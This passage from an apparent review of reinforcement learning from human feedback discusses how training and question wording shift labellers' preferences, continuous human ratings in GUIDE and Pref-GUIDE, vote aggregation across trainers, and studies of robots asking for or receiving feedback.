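In the first experiment, one group of 64 people saw each clip's partial return, a second group of 65 saw its regret, and a control group of 50 saw only the clips. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use the numbers. This method isn't practical, because calculating the numbers requires knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal, but it shows how easily people's choices can shift.

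The second experiment trained people to calculate one of the two quantities. They calculated it for several clips, practised on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback, and read about mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a van because it might score more later. The ten people in each group then each judged 50 pairs without feedback. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups said which path had the highest "score so far" (partial return) or "biggest possible final score". When both clips start in the same place, the clip with the bigger possible final score always has less regret.

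The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group and 50 pairs each. The control group was again asked which path they preferred. A second group was asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage them to follow partial return, and a third was asked which path "reflects better decision-making", to encourage them to follow regret.

Two follow-ups had ten people per group. In one, people who had trained with the van judged a spaceship game with different rewards. In the other, the van's map had tunnels that sent it to another tunnel at random. Because the outcome then depends partly on luck, regret differs from a third quantity, the change in expected return. A lucky exit beside the destination raises the van's expected return, but it doesn't make entering the tunnel a better decision.

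The table shows how often labellers chose the clip that the target model ranks higher. The last column compares how often the rewards learned from each group's labels and from the control group's labels led to near-optimal driving.

| Change | Target model | Match, control group | Match, influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
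| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
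| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing numbers on the screen and training people each shifted their choices towards partial return by more than 20 percentage points. Rewording the question shifted them by about 10, and no wording in this table significantly increased the match with regret. One reason is that people already leaned towards regret. In every control group where the researchers measured both, more labels matched regret than partial return.

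Regret training had no effect on choices in the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired from learning about regret and then learning a second game. These participants found it harder to focus than people trained in partial return, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had been taught, so lack of skill may explain the result better than tiredness.

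In the tunnel experiment, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to think about the change in expected return. Instead, it significantly shifted them towards regret, according to a more sensitive measure based on the probability the model assigns to each label. Wording can evidently influence labellers, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict in which direction.

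The significance tests treat labels as independent, although each person gave about 50. If people within a group typically differ by 10 points in how well they match a model, the gap between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gains of 22 and 26 points from partial return training are much too large to be chance, but the 7-point gain from regret training could be. The results also describe only people who understood the game well, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks.

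The better rewards in the first experiment have another possible cause. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of the partial return group's labels and 41% of the regret group's, but 21% of the control group's. These pairs are especially useful to an algorithm that assumes partial return. The later experiments avoided this problem by giving every group the same pairs.

### Why better-matched labels produced a worse reward

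People trained in partial return followed the model fairly well, yet the algorithm that assumes partial return learned worse rewards from their labels than from the control group's, probably because their labels lacked some information about the reward.

Suppose the algorithm's estimate of the reward is 2 points too high for every move, so that an ordinary move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. The estimated totals for any two three-move clips are then both 6 points too high, so the error doesn't change the difference between them. No label on such a pair can reveal the error, but it ruins the policy, because the van can earn points forever by never arriving. If one clip reaches the destination in two moves, its total is only 4 points too high while the three-move clip's is 6 points too high, so a label on that pair helps reveal the error.

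The clips in the training experiment came from random driving, which seldom reaches the destination. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial pairs in which the vehicle in one clip reached the destination early, the algorithm learned good rewards more often from every group's labels. This supports the explanation, although a program that used the true reward labelled those pairs.

The same algorithm learned good rewards from people trained in *regret*, even without the extra pairs. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that this is because, when people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it learns advantages instead of rewards. An advantage measures how much worse a move is than the best one. The best move scores 0 and every other move scores less, so the agent gains nothing by wandering. Matching people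 to the algorithm's assumption therefore isn't always best, and with these clips the mismatch worked better.

### What the labeller thinks the agent can do

Regret scores a clip as if the agent will behave perfectly after it ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people may instead judge a clip by what they think the agent can do. For the delivery robot, the landing route is worth 9 and the canteen route 8.1. If the robot falls down the stairs on one trip in five, the landing route is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. So a porter who thinks the robot is steady should choose the landing, and one who has seen it wobble should choose the canteen.

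In their model, people compare clips by the advantage of each action under the policy they imagine the agent will follow. The ideal belief is the one whose labels produce the best policy the agent can actually learn. If a labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the final policy loses at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 5. An agent reaches this limit if it makes the same mistake at every step, losing 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on. The proof assumes error-free labels on single moves and an agent that stores a separate choice for each state.

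Dandekar and colleagues then simulated labellers with different beliefs. The agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and took a random action on a fixed share of its steps. A program labelled clips of the agent using an assumed value for that share, which could be wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Random actions the labeller assumed | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
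|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect agent) | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that assuming a perfect agent is often a poor basis for labels. With that assumption, the two clumsiest agents learned to walk too close to the cliff, but they scored only 0.37 and 1.09 points lower than with a correct belief. It was the best assumption for the other two agents, even the one that acted randomly 10% of the time. Underestimating a perfect agent lowered its score by at least 4.43 points, so in this grid underestimating agents did more harm than overestimating them.

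To test whether beliefs affect real labels, the researchers recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138, in three groups of 46. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but in each pair the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car either overtook a slow driver or stayed behind.

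People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen safe driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

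A crash may make people more cautious about driving in general, not just about this car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car needed to learn, and a language model rated the answers as showing more concern about safety after the crash video. But people who have just watched a crash would mention safety whether or not they expected the car to crash again. Nobody trained an agent on these labels, so the study doesn't show that more accurate beliefs lead to better driving.

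Labellers get conflicting advice from the two lines of research. Someone trained to choose the "biggest possible final score" learns to assume perfect behaviour after the clip, which can be a mistake if the agent is clumsy. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the current agent's behaviour so that they know what it can do; showing only its successes would be manipulation.

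### Whose preference ends up in the label

The obvious objection to training labellers is that it replaces their preferences with the experimenter's. How much this matters depends on why the designer asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers who apply the designers' judgement to new cases, those who provide independent evidence, and those who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Training the first group is unobjectionable. But Coyne argues that calibrating the third group with worked examples suppresses the independence their authority depends on.

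Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how people express their goals. For example, someone who wants the parcel delivered chooses clip B when judging by regret and clip A when judging by partial return. If an algorithm knows which rule the person used and has enough suitable pairs of clips, it can infer the same goal from either set of answers.

They also consider whether training simply taught people the points better, which should have made the trained groups' labels fit both models better. But labels from people trained in partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did, so these people had learned a particular way of judging.

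The people trained to follow a rule didn't all agree with it. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained in partial return rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. This fits the reply, since people can follow a rule without changing their minds. But it also means that people sometimes chose a clip they didn't think was better, so it would be a mistake to read those labels as plain opinions.

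The reply also assumes that people already have a settled goal, which the training leaves unchanged. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often construct a preference only when asked. In one dataset they examined, a person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, 16.7% of people's harmfulness ratings for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one option is clearly better, so the problem may be smaller for van routes than for moral questions.

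The van experiments can't settle the dispute, because the experimenters gave the participants their goal. The results show that people can learn to express an assigned goal in a particular form, but not what happens to a goal of their own.

A fairer test would give people a familiar task and no points, train one group to judge by partial return and another by regret, and learn a reward from each group's preferences with the matching formula. If the reply is right, the two rewards should lead to similar behaviour, and untrained people who watch the finished agents should approve of both. Asking people about the same pairs twice before any training would also show how stable their preferences were.

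## Fifty people rating an agent in real time

People's standards can change even during a single session of feedback. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people continuously rated agents that were learning three video games. Most agents learned the harder games faster with the ratings than without them. Ji and Chen (2025) reused these ratings in *Pref-GUIDE* and found that people had rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They trained better agents by comparing only ratings given within five seconds of each other, and still better ones by combining the votes of models of all 50 people.

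### A rating every half second

The participants were adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games. Each held the mouse cursor over a window on the screen, and the cursor's position set a rating between −1 and 1. The system recorded about two ratings a second, for five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes in each of the other two games.

In Bowling, the agent rolls ten balls and earns a point for each pin it hits. In Find Treasure, it explores a maze it can only partly see. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for finding the treasure, and each attempt lasts at most 15 seconds. Hide and Seek has the same rewards, but the target runs away by fixed rules. Duke University's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* describes the playing field as a square with a C-shaped barrier in the middle. Most of the square stays black until the seeker gets there.

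Ten minutes of hovering produces about 1,200 ratings, more than a third of what Cobot's 254 users gave in five months. Availability is therefore close to 100%, but it is weak evidence of engagement, because the mouse always rests somewhere. Someone who looks away for 20 seconds with the mouse at 0.6 still gives 40 ratings of 0.6. With buttons, the same person would have stopped giving ratings, and the gap would be visible in the data.

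People also react late, so the system moved every rating back in time by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves.

The system uses reward shaping, adding the person's rating to the game's reward for each step. Suppose the agent turns into an unexplored corridor and the person rates this 0.7. The step earns −1 + 0.7 = −0.3. If the agent returns to an area it has already explored and the person rates this −0.5, the step earns −1.5. Without the ratings, both steps would earn −1, and the agent couldn't tell which was better until it found the treasure.

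Adding praise to the reward can lead an agent to repeat pointless loops, as in the kitchen task. These games happen to prevent that, because the highest possible rating is 1, which only cancels the penalty for a step, and a game of Bowling always has ten rolls. A designer who added ratings to the reward in a task without a step penalty would have to check for loops. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this kind of sum, adding a learned human reward to the task's own reward, with a weight that sets how much the human part counts.

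### A stand-in for one person

While the person is rating, a second neural network learns to predict the ratings from what is on the screen and what the agent does. It trains on four attempts out of five, and the researchers use the fifth to check that it isn't just memorising. When the person leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings in the sum and training continues.

The network is a simulated adviser that imitates a particular person and needs only that person's ratings, unlike an oracle or the averaged students in Mountain Car. The same laboratory had also written scripts that rate an agent using knowledge of the task. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), the paper on the software platform behind these experiments, recommends such scripts only for debugging an algorithm, because nobody would have that knowledge in a new real-world task.

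### How the agents did

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with four alternatives. Two were standard algorithms, DDPG and SAC, that learned from the game's reward alone. GUIDE is built on DDPG, so DDPG's results show what the agent would have done without a person. The third was an improved version of TAMER, whose trainers clicked "positive" or "negative" buttons. The fourth was DDPG with a detailed reward, written by experts, for exploring while the target was out of sight and getting closer once it was visible. The researchers treated this agent as an upper limit because its feedback was never late or mistaken.

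In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. With the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate in the two harder games was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's and up to 50 points higher than TAMER's. With all 50 trainers, GUIDE still beat DDPG by a wide margin and TAMER by up to 40 points. It also reached the standard algorithms' level in half the training time.

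Part of the benefit seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of ratings, guided agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents, but the difference disappeared later in training. The game gives no points for exploring, so people were supplying a reward that the programmers had left out.

GUIDE's lead over TAMER is harder to interpret. GUIDE's trainers gave finer ratings, but its agents also received the game's reward and took future rewards into account, while TAMER's agents learned only to maximize the trainer's rating of the current step. Testing an agent that learns from button presses added to the game's reward would show how much the hovering contributes.

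It's also unclear how much the stand-in helped. No baseline agent had ten minutes of human ratings and then continued with the game's reward alone, so the later scores don't separate the stand-in's effect from the head start the person gave.

### Six tests of the trainers

Before training began, everyone took six short tests with six trials each.

| Test | What the person had to do |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen within 5 seconds |
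| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Watch a ball move for 5 seconds, then predict where it will be one second after it restarts |
| Mental rotation | Find which of three shapes can't be rotated to match a target, within 8 seconds |
| Mental fitting | Find which of three pieces fits a target, within 8 seconds |
| Spatial mapping | Watch an agent move through a maze with a restricted view, then pick out the maze from three |

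People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001). Mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors overall, and people with quick reflexes tended to train better agents in Hide and Seek. The strength of the correlation is unknown because the published coefficient lies outside the possible range of −1 to 1.

*CREW* reports a similar pattern for 50 people who trained agents with the button version of TAMER. Those who did well at rotation, fitting and predicting the ball trained better agents in Find Treasure, and those with quick reflexes trained better agents in Hide and Seek. The paper does not draw a general conclusion from this. It looks at 24 correlations, counting the totals, so about one would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The agreement between the two papers is also weaker evidence if some people took part in both experiments.

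None of this shows that spatial skill makes someone a better trainer. The tests and the training were both done on a screen, with a mouse, under time pressure, so people who play a lot of video games might do well at both. People who tried harder that day might also do well at both.

The correlation with reflexes, at least, has a plausible explanation. In Hide and Seek, the system assumes that everyone's ratings are one second late. If someone takes 1.5 seconds, the system applies each rating to the step after the one they meant. Measuring each person's delay and correcting for it would test this explanation. If it is right, the correction should help slow trainers most and weaken the correlation. Correcting for delay would also be more useful than choosing trainers by their reflexes, since the person who knows the task may not be the one who reacts fastest.

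### The same behaviour with different ratings

Ji and Chen reused the ratings from GUIDE, each attached to three consecutive images of the game and the agent's actions. They used an image-recognition network to place similar moments close together on a map. If people had rated consistently, neighbouring points would have had similar ratings. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek they often differed, though the pattern was less clear in Bowling. For one participant, the researchers also picked out pairs of moments that looked almost the same but were at least 100 steps (roughly 50 seconds) apart. The ratings within these pairs were very different.

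Their explanation is that people's expectations rise. Early in training, a person rewards an agent for exploring at all, but later they expect it to head for the goal. This fits the virtual dog experiment, in which people's ratings of a step depended on what the dog usually did.

The maps show that ratings were inconsistent, but not why. They are coloured by rating, not time, so a steady rise in a person's standards would look much like their hand wandering. A rating recorded one step late could also make it look as if the person had judged two identical moments differently. Three images also leave out most of an attempt. Walking down an empty corridor is sensible the first time and wasteful the third, even if the last second and a half looks the same. It would help to plot the ratings of similar moments against time. Rising standards should lower them over the session, while the other causes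 should scatter them in both directions.

### From ratings to pairs

Whatever the cause, a network that predicts raw ratings can learn the wrong preference when a person's standards change. Suppose a person is generous at first and gives an agent 0.2 for standing by a wall. Eight minutes later the person, now stricter, gives −0.1 for exploring a new corridor. If the agent mostly stood by walls early on and mostly explored later, the network will learn that walls are better than corridors.

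Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, compares ratings only within a group of ten consecutive ratings. Each group covers five seconds, and Ji and Chen assume that the person's standard barely changes in that time. Ten ratings make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating is preferred if the ratings differ by at least 5% of the whole range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1). Smaller differences count as ties.

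Suppose the agent stands by a wall (rated 0.20), turns round (0.26) and enters a new corridor (0.60). These three ratings form three pairs.

| Pair | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and turn | 0.06 | Tie |
| Wall and corridor | 0.40 | Corridor preferred |
| Turn and corridor | 0.34 | Corridor preferred |

If the person later rates the same three moments 0.7 lower, at −0.50, −0.44 and −0.10, the differences and the labels stay the same. A reward model then learns from the labels using the Bradley–Terry formula, as it would from ordinary comparisons of clips. The window moves forward one rating at a time, so a ten-minute session yields about 54,000 labels on about 10,800 different pairs.

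All those labels still come from 1,200 ratings, so one slip of the mouse in the middle of a session affects 90 labels. The tie rule limits the damage when a person looks away for 20 seconds, because a mouse that stays at 0.6 produces only ties. The network that predicts raw ratings would instead learn that everything the agent did in that time was good.

The conversion works if a person becomes stricter about everything at once. But if they change their mind about which of two behaviours is better, their early and late labels contradict each other, and the reward model averages them. The method also discards how high or low the ratings were, including the fact that both moments were terrible.

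Other methods also deal with changing standards. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that reminds people of their standards by showing them four attempts they have already scored, and lets them revise the old scores. This addresses the shift in standards directly, but people giving a rating every half second could not consult four earlier attempts each time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* lets the rating classes change during training, with fine distinctions among bad attempts early on and a single "low quality" class for them later. However, programs rather than people gave the ratings in its tests of this feature.

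### Letting fifty models vote

Pref-GUIDE Voting uses the reward models of all the participants to relabel each pair of moments. Each model gives one vote to the moment it scores higher, or half a vote to each if the scores are close. A moment's label is its share of the votes. If 30 of the 50 models score the corridor higher, 10 score the two about the same and 10 score the wall higher, the corridor gets (30 + 5) ÷ 50 = 0.7.

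A final reward model learns from these shares. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a share of 0.7 means the preferred option should score ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other. A majority vote would label the pair 1, as if everyone had agreed, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

To compare the versions, Ji and Chen kept training the agents that people had already guided, this time without people, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games.

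- **Individual conversion** beat GUIDE's original stand-in in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 people with the best test scores. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below the original in Find Treasure.
- **Voting** gave the best results in every game, with either group. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek it also beat the reward written by experts, which the earlier paper had treated as an upper limit.

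Ji and Chen blame the result in Find Treasure on noisy and biased ratings from weaker trainers. Converting ratings into preferences may make this noise worse. If a shaky hand moves a rating by more than 0.1, the change becomes a preference that counts as much as any other, whereas it would be only a small error for a network that predicts raw ratings.

It is not very surprising that the ratings beat the experts' reward, which depended on the area explored and the distance to the target. In a maze, getting closer to the target isn't always progress. If the distance was measured in a straight line, the agent earned points for walking into a dead end next to the target, where a person could see the wall in the way. The result shows that 50 people's ratings can improve on one reasonable hand-written reward, but a better reward might still outperform them.

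Removing the five-second window, removing the tie rule, and replacing the vote shares with a plain majority each made agents worse. In Bowling, but not in the other two games, training a single reward model on everyone's pooled labels worked better than voting, perhaps because people disagreed less about Bowling.

### Did the vote filter out bad trainers?

Voting did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. According to Ji and Chen, this is because voting dilutes the noise from less consistent trainers while keeping what is useful in their ratings. They also counted how often each group was on the winning side.

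| Group by test score | Share of the people | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

These figures don't fit the explanation well. If the bottom group's models had been much noisier, they should have lost more votes. If models from the top group were on the winning side 80% of the time, those from the middle group 70% and those from the bottom group 60%, the groups' shares of the winning votes would be about 34%, 40% and 26%. The actual shares almost match the size of each group, and even in Hide and Seek, a model from the top group won only about 7% more often than one from the bottom group.

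Test scores therefore predicted how well a person's own agent did, but barely predicted whether that person's model agreed with the others about which moment was better. The weaker trainers' ratings may have differed in ways that aren't reflected in the vote, such as timing or the size of the gaps between scores. Or everyone's model may have been noisy, so averaging helped them all.

If all 50 people react later than the system assumes, however, their models share the mistake and the vote confirms it.

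### What the stand-in copies

In the longer experiment, each person rated the agent for ten minutes. The agent then trained for another 50 minutes, so five-sixths of the training took none of the person's time.

In return, the agent gets a stand-in that reflects how the person rated during those ten minutes. The original stand-in learns from the whole session at once, so it blends generous early ratings with strict later ones. It also copies lapses of attention and can't correct them later. The five-second comparisons reduce the effect of drift, but they don't show what the person would want next.

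That matters because the agent keeps improving. If the person had stayed, they might have stopped praising the agent for entering a new corridor once it did so every time. The stand-in's only inputs are the screen and the action, so it keeps giving praise. The agent may also reach situations that never came up while the person was there. The Pong agent had the same problem when all its labels came from the start of training.

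In a later study from the same laboratory, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean everybody gave the same rating both times. Between the two rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned a program to the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged idea's score also rose, by 0.44, and correcting for that rise removed the apparent improvement.

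This is weaker evidence of drift than the title suggests. The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and after the correction the effect of tuning could range from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45. The finding of low reliability is better supported, so a stand-in trained on one round of ratings will reproduce many ratings that the person wouldn't give again.

The evidence that GUIDE's stand-in rates as the person would is a few examples of its predictions on new attempts. A better check would be to bring the person back after the 50 minutes to rate the improved agent, and compare their ratings with the stand-in's. An occasional minute of fresh ratings might also be enough to keep the stand-in up to date.

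### When people want different things

Ji and Chen treat disagreement between people as bias and noise. That's reasonable in Find Treasure, where everyone judged the same task and success is clearly defined, but it would be a mistake where people have different goals.

Suppose 50 people work in the building with the delivery robot. Thirty want their parcels quickly and prefer the landing, and 20 worry about the stairs and prefer the canteen. The landing gets a share of 0.6. Because the robot chooses the route with the highest reward, even a small lead sends it over the landing on every trip, and the 20 never get the route they prefer. If they include the only porter who has seen a trolley fall, the majority has also outvoted the one person with the relevant knowledge.

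Ten people who prefer the landing and 40 who don't mind also produce a share of (10 + 20) ÷ 50 = 0.6, but then the landing is a fine choice because nobody objects to it. The final reward model doesn't distinguish a building where people disagree from one where most don't mind. It also doesn't reflect how much people care, since each model counts as one vote whether it predicts a slight advantage or a disaster.

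With three routes, the votes can go in a circle. If a third of the people rank them, from best to worst, landing, canteen, courtyard; another third canteen, courtyard, landing; and the rest courtyard, landing, canteen, then two-thirds prefer the landing to the canteen, two-thirds the canteen to the courtyard, and two-thirds the courtyard to the landing. No set of scores can reproduce this. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three routes the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

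Weighting the votes doesn't necessarily help. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) combines several trainers' feedback using a model of how much to trust each one. This makes sense when some trainers are careless, but if trust depends on agreeing with the others, a person with an unusual goal will look unreliable.

Pref-GUIDE could treat people separately, because it already trains a reward model for each person before the vote. A designer could look for groups of people whose models consistently disagree and ask them why. Where the agent serves one person at a time, it could use that person's model, much as Cobot kept a separate record of each user's preferences.

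## Robots: who starts the exchange, and what it costs the person

In GUIDE, people rated the agent continuously because every mouse position counted as a rating. Someone working beside a robot has other things to do, so a designer has to decide whether the robot asks for feedback, the person offers it, or the person takes over the controls. People give more feedback when prompted, but in a 2026 experiment the feedback they volunteered was more closely related to how safe they felt than the feedback they gave when asked. Taking over gives the robot much more information, but it requires someone who can steer a robot and is watching when it goes wrong.

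### A robot that asked after every example

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot, Simon, to recognise pictures made of two paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. People arranged two shapes and told Simon whether the result was a house. The study is an early measurement of how a learner's questions affect its teacher, though it wasn't reinforcement learning, because Simon was learning categories rather than a policy.

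Each participant taught four versions of the robot Simon. The first never asked questions. The second asked for a particular new example after every label. The third asked only when it was no longer learning much from the teacher's examples, and the fourth only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

The questions helped Simon learn. Each picture has six features: the colour, shape and size of both pieces. After one correct example of a house, each feature may or may not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible definitions. If Simon asks to see the same picture with one feature changed, either answer rules out half of the remaining definitions, so six such questions are enough. Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught the exact definition. All three versions with questions did significantly better, with no significant difference between them.

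Constant questioning left people feeling less in charge. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), they gave that version 4.46, the highest of any. Some felt bombarded. Besides the participants who began to "turn their brain off", others lost track of what they were teaching, according to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014). Neither paper gives the number of people who reacted in these ways. Participants also rated this version the easiest to teach. One found it easy "because I didn't have to think", so boredom and ease may have been the same experience.

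People answered a larger share of the robot Simon's questions when it asked them constantly, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore more. Between the two less insistent versions, two-thirds of people preferred the one that waited for permission to ask. The questions didn't save significant time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the definition.

The comparison with the silent robot has two weaknesses. Everyone taught the silent version first, so practice may explain part of the later improvement. Each version also came with its own picture, and many people judged how easy a version was by how intuitive they found the picture.

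A robot's questions can also relieve the teacher of some work. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people taught a robot about their belongings while tidying objects in a simulated home, again without reinforcement learning. Overall workload didn't differ significantly whether people taught unprompted, answered questions afterwards or answered them during the task. But when the robot asked questions, people found it less of a burden to track what they still had to teach it. Eleven of the 18 liked questions during the task best, although some said the questions interrupted them.

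### Prompted and volunteered feedback

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested who should start the exchange when a person is busy. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes. A robot brought the crates and took them away, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants used thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a feedback window to rate whether the robot had kept a sufficient distance from others. One group opened the window whenever they liked, while for the other group it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

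| | Volunteered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 23 | 21 |
| Average number of answers | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| Average share of thumbs-up | 78% | 93% |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.2 thumbs-down per volunteer and 0.6 per prompted person. Volunteers said less but complained about twice as often.

Volunteers' answers also matched more closely with a questionnaire on perceived safety that everyone completed afterwards. Among volunteers, a person who scored one unit higher on the study's normalised safety scale had about 2.9 times the odds of giving a thumbs-up, compared with only 1.07 times among prompted people. The size of this difference is uncertain, since the ratio of the two figures could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.7.

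Coroiu and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback at the moment they feel unsafe. But they name two faults in the prompts that could have produced the same result. The window appeared just after the robot finished a job, which encourages approval. The robot also always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient". Because 93% of answers were positive, there was little variation for any measure of safety to explain.

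They also suggest that volunteers were more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates for danger to the participant are in the opposite direction. As the robot came closer to hitting the person, a thumbs-up became slightly less likely in the prompted group (a coefficient of −0.114) and slightly more likely among volunteers (−0.114 + 0.16 = 0.046). The data are too uncertain to establish either trend. The researchers also didn't train a robot on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which group's feedback would produce a safer robot.

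They measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. They found no credible difference between the groups in workload or in the time spent on each answer, and conclude that prompting brings in more data at no extra effort. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated difference in workload was −0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to 0.48, so a real difference in either direction is possible. Nine answers in 15 minutes is also a light load, much lighter than answering a question from Simon after every example, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue.

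Easy tasks make workload hard to study. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a 2026 study in which people guided a robot arm carrying coffee, found that their workload was low no matter how the robot asked for help. It suggests that differences might appear only in more strenuous work.

Few researchers have looked for such effects. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 for their review and kept 20 publications that used real people and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Eight measured how much feedback people gave, which was the most common measure of feedback. Two examined whether the feedback was correct, and one examined its timing. Five measured mental workload, and one measured perceived safety. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and participants in the larger studies didn't represent the intended users.

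### The four people who gave no feedback

Forty-eight people finished the virtual-reality experiment, but the researchers excluded four because they never gave feedback. That is understandable in a study of what feedback contains, but it removes the lowest scorers from any measure of engagement. The averages of 5.24 and 9.22 describe how much feedback people gave if they gave any. A designer also needs to know that one person in 12 gave none.

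The paper doesn't state which group the four belonged to, and the averages depend on it. If all four were in the group that was free to volunteer, that group's average falls to 23 × 5.24 ÷ 27 = 4.46, and 15% of the group never took part. If the researchers assigned 24 people to each group, only one of the four was in the volunteer group, and the other three were prompted but ignored every prompt. The averages would then be 5.02 for the volunteer group and 8.07 for the prompted group, and prompting would look less reliable than the table suggests.

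These four may have been content, absorbed in the crates or unable to work the controller. The Pac-Man and dog-training studies showed that silence can be informative, but someone has to find out what it means. The four could also have stayed in the workload comparison, which didn't require feedback.

### Taking over the controls

A person who takes over from a robot shows it what to do, whereas a thumbs-down only signals that something was wrong. Suppose the porter sees the delivery robot drifting towards the stairs, grabs a joystick and steers the robot to the canteen. If the steering takes ten seconds and the system records ten steps a second, it stores 100 pairs, each made up of a situation and the porter's joystick movement in that situation.

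Imitation learning makes the robot more likely to copy the porter's movement in each of those situations, and it needs no reward. Reinforcement learning adds the recorded steps to the robot's own experience and still uses the reward to help determine which movements are worth repeating.

Corrections teach a robot how to recover from mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations leave out. If a robot has been trained only on examples of good driving, one small error leads to the next. In theory, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the harm from such errors, but the harm only doubles if the robot learns the right movement for the situations it actually gets into.

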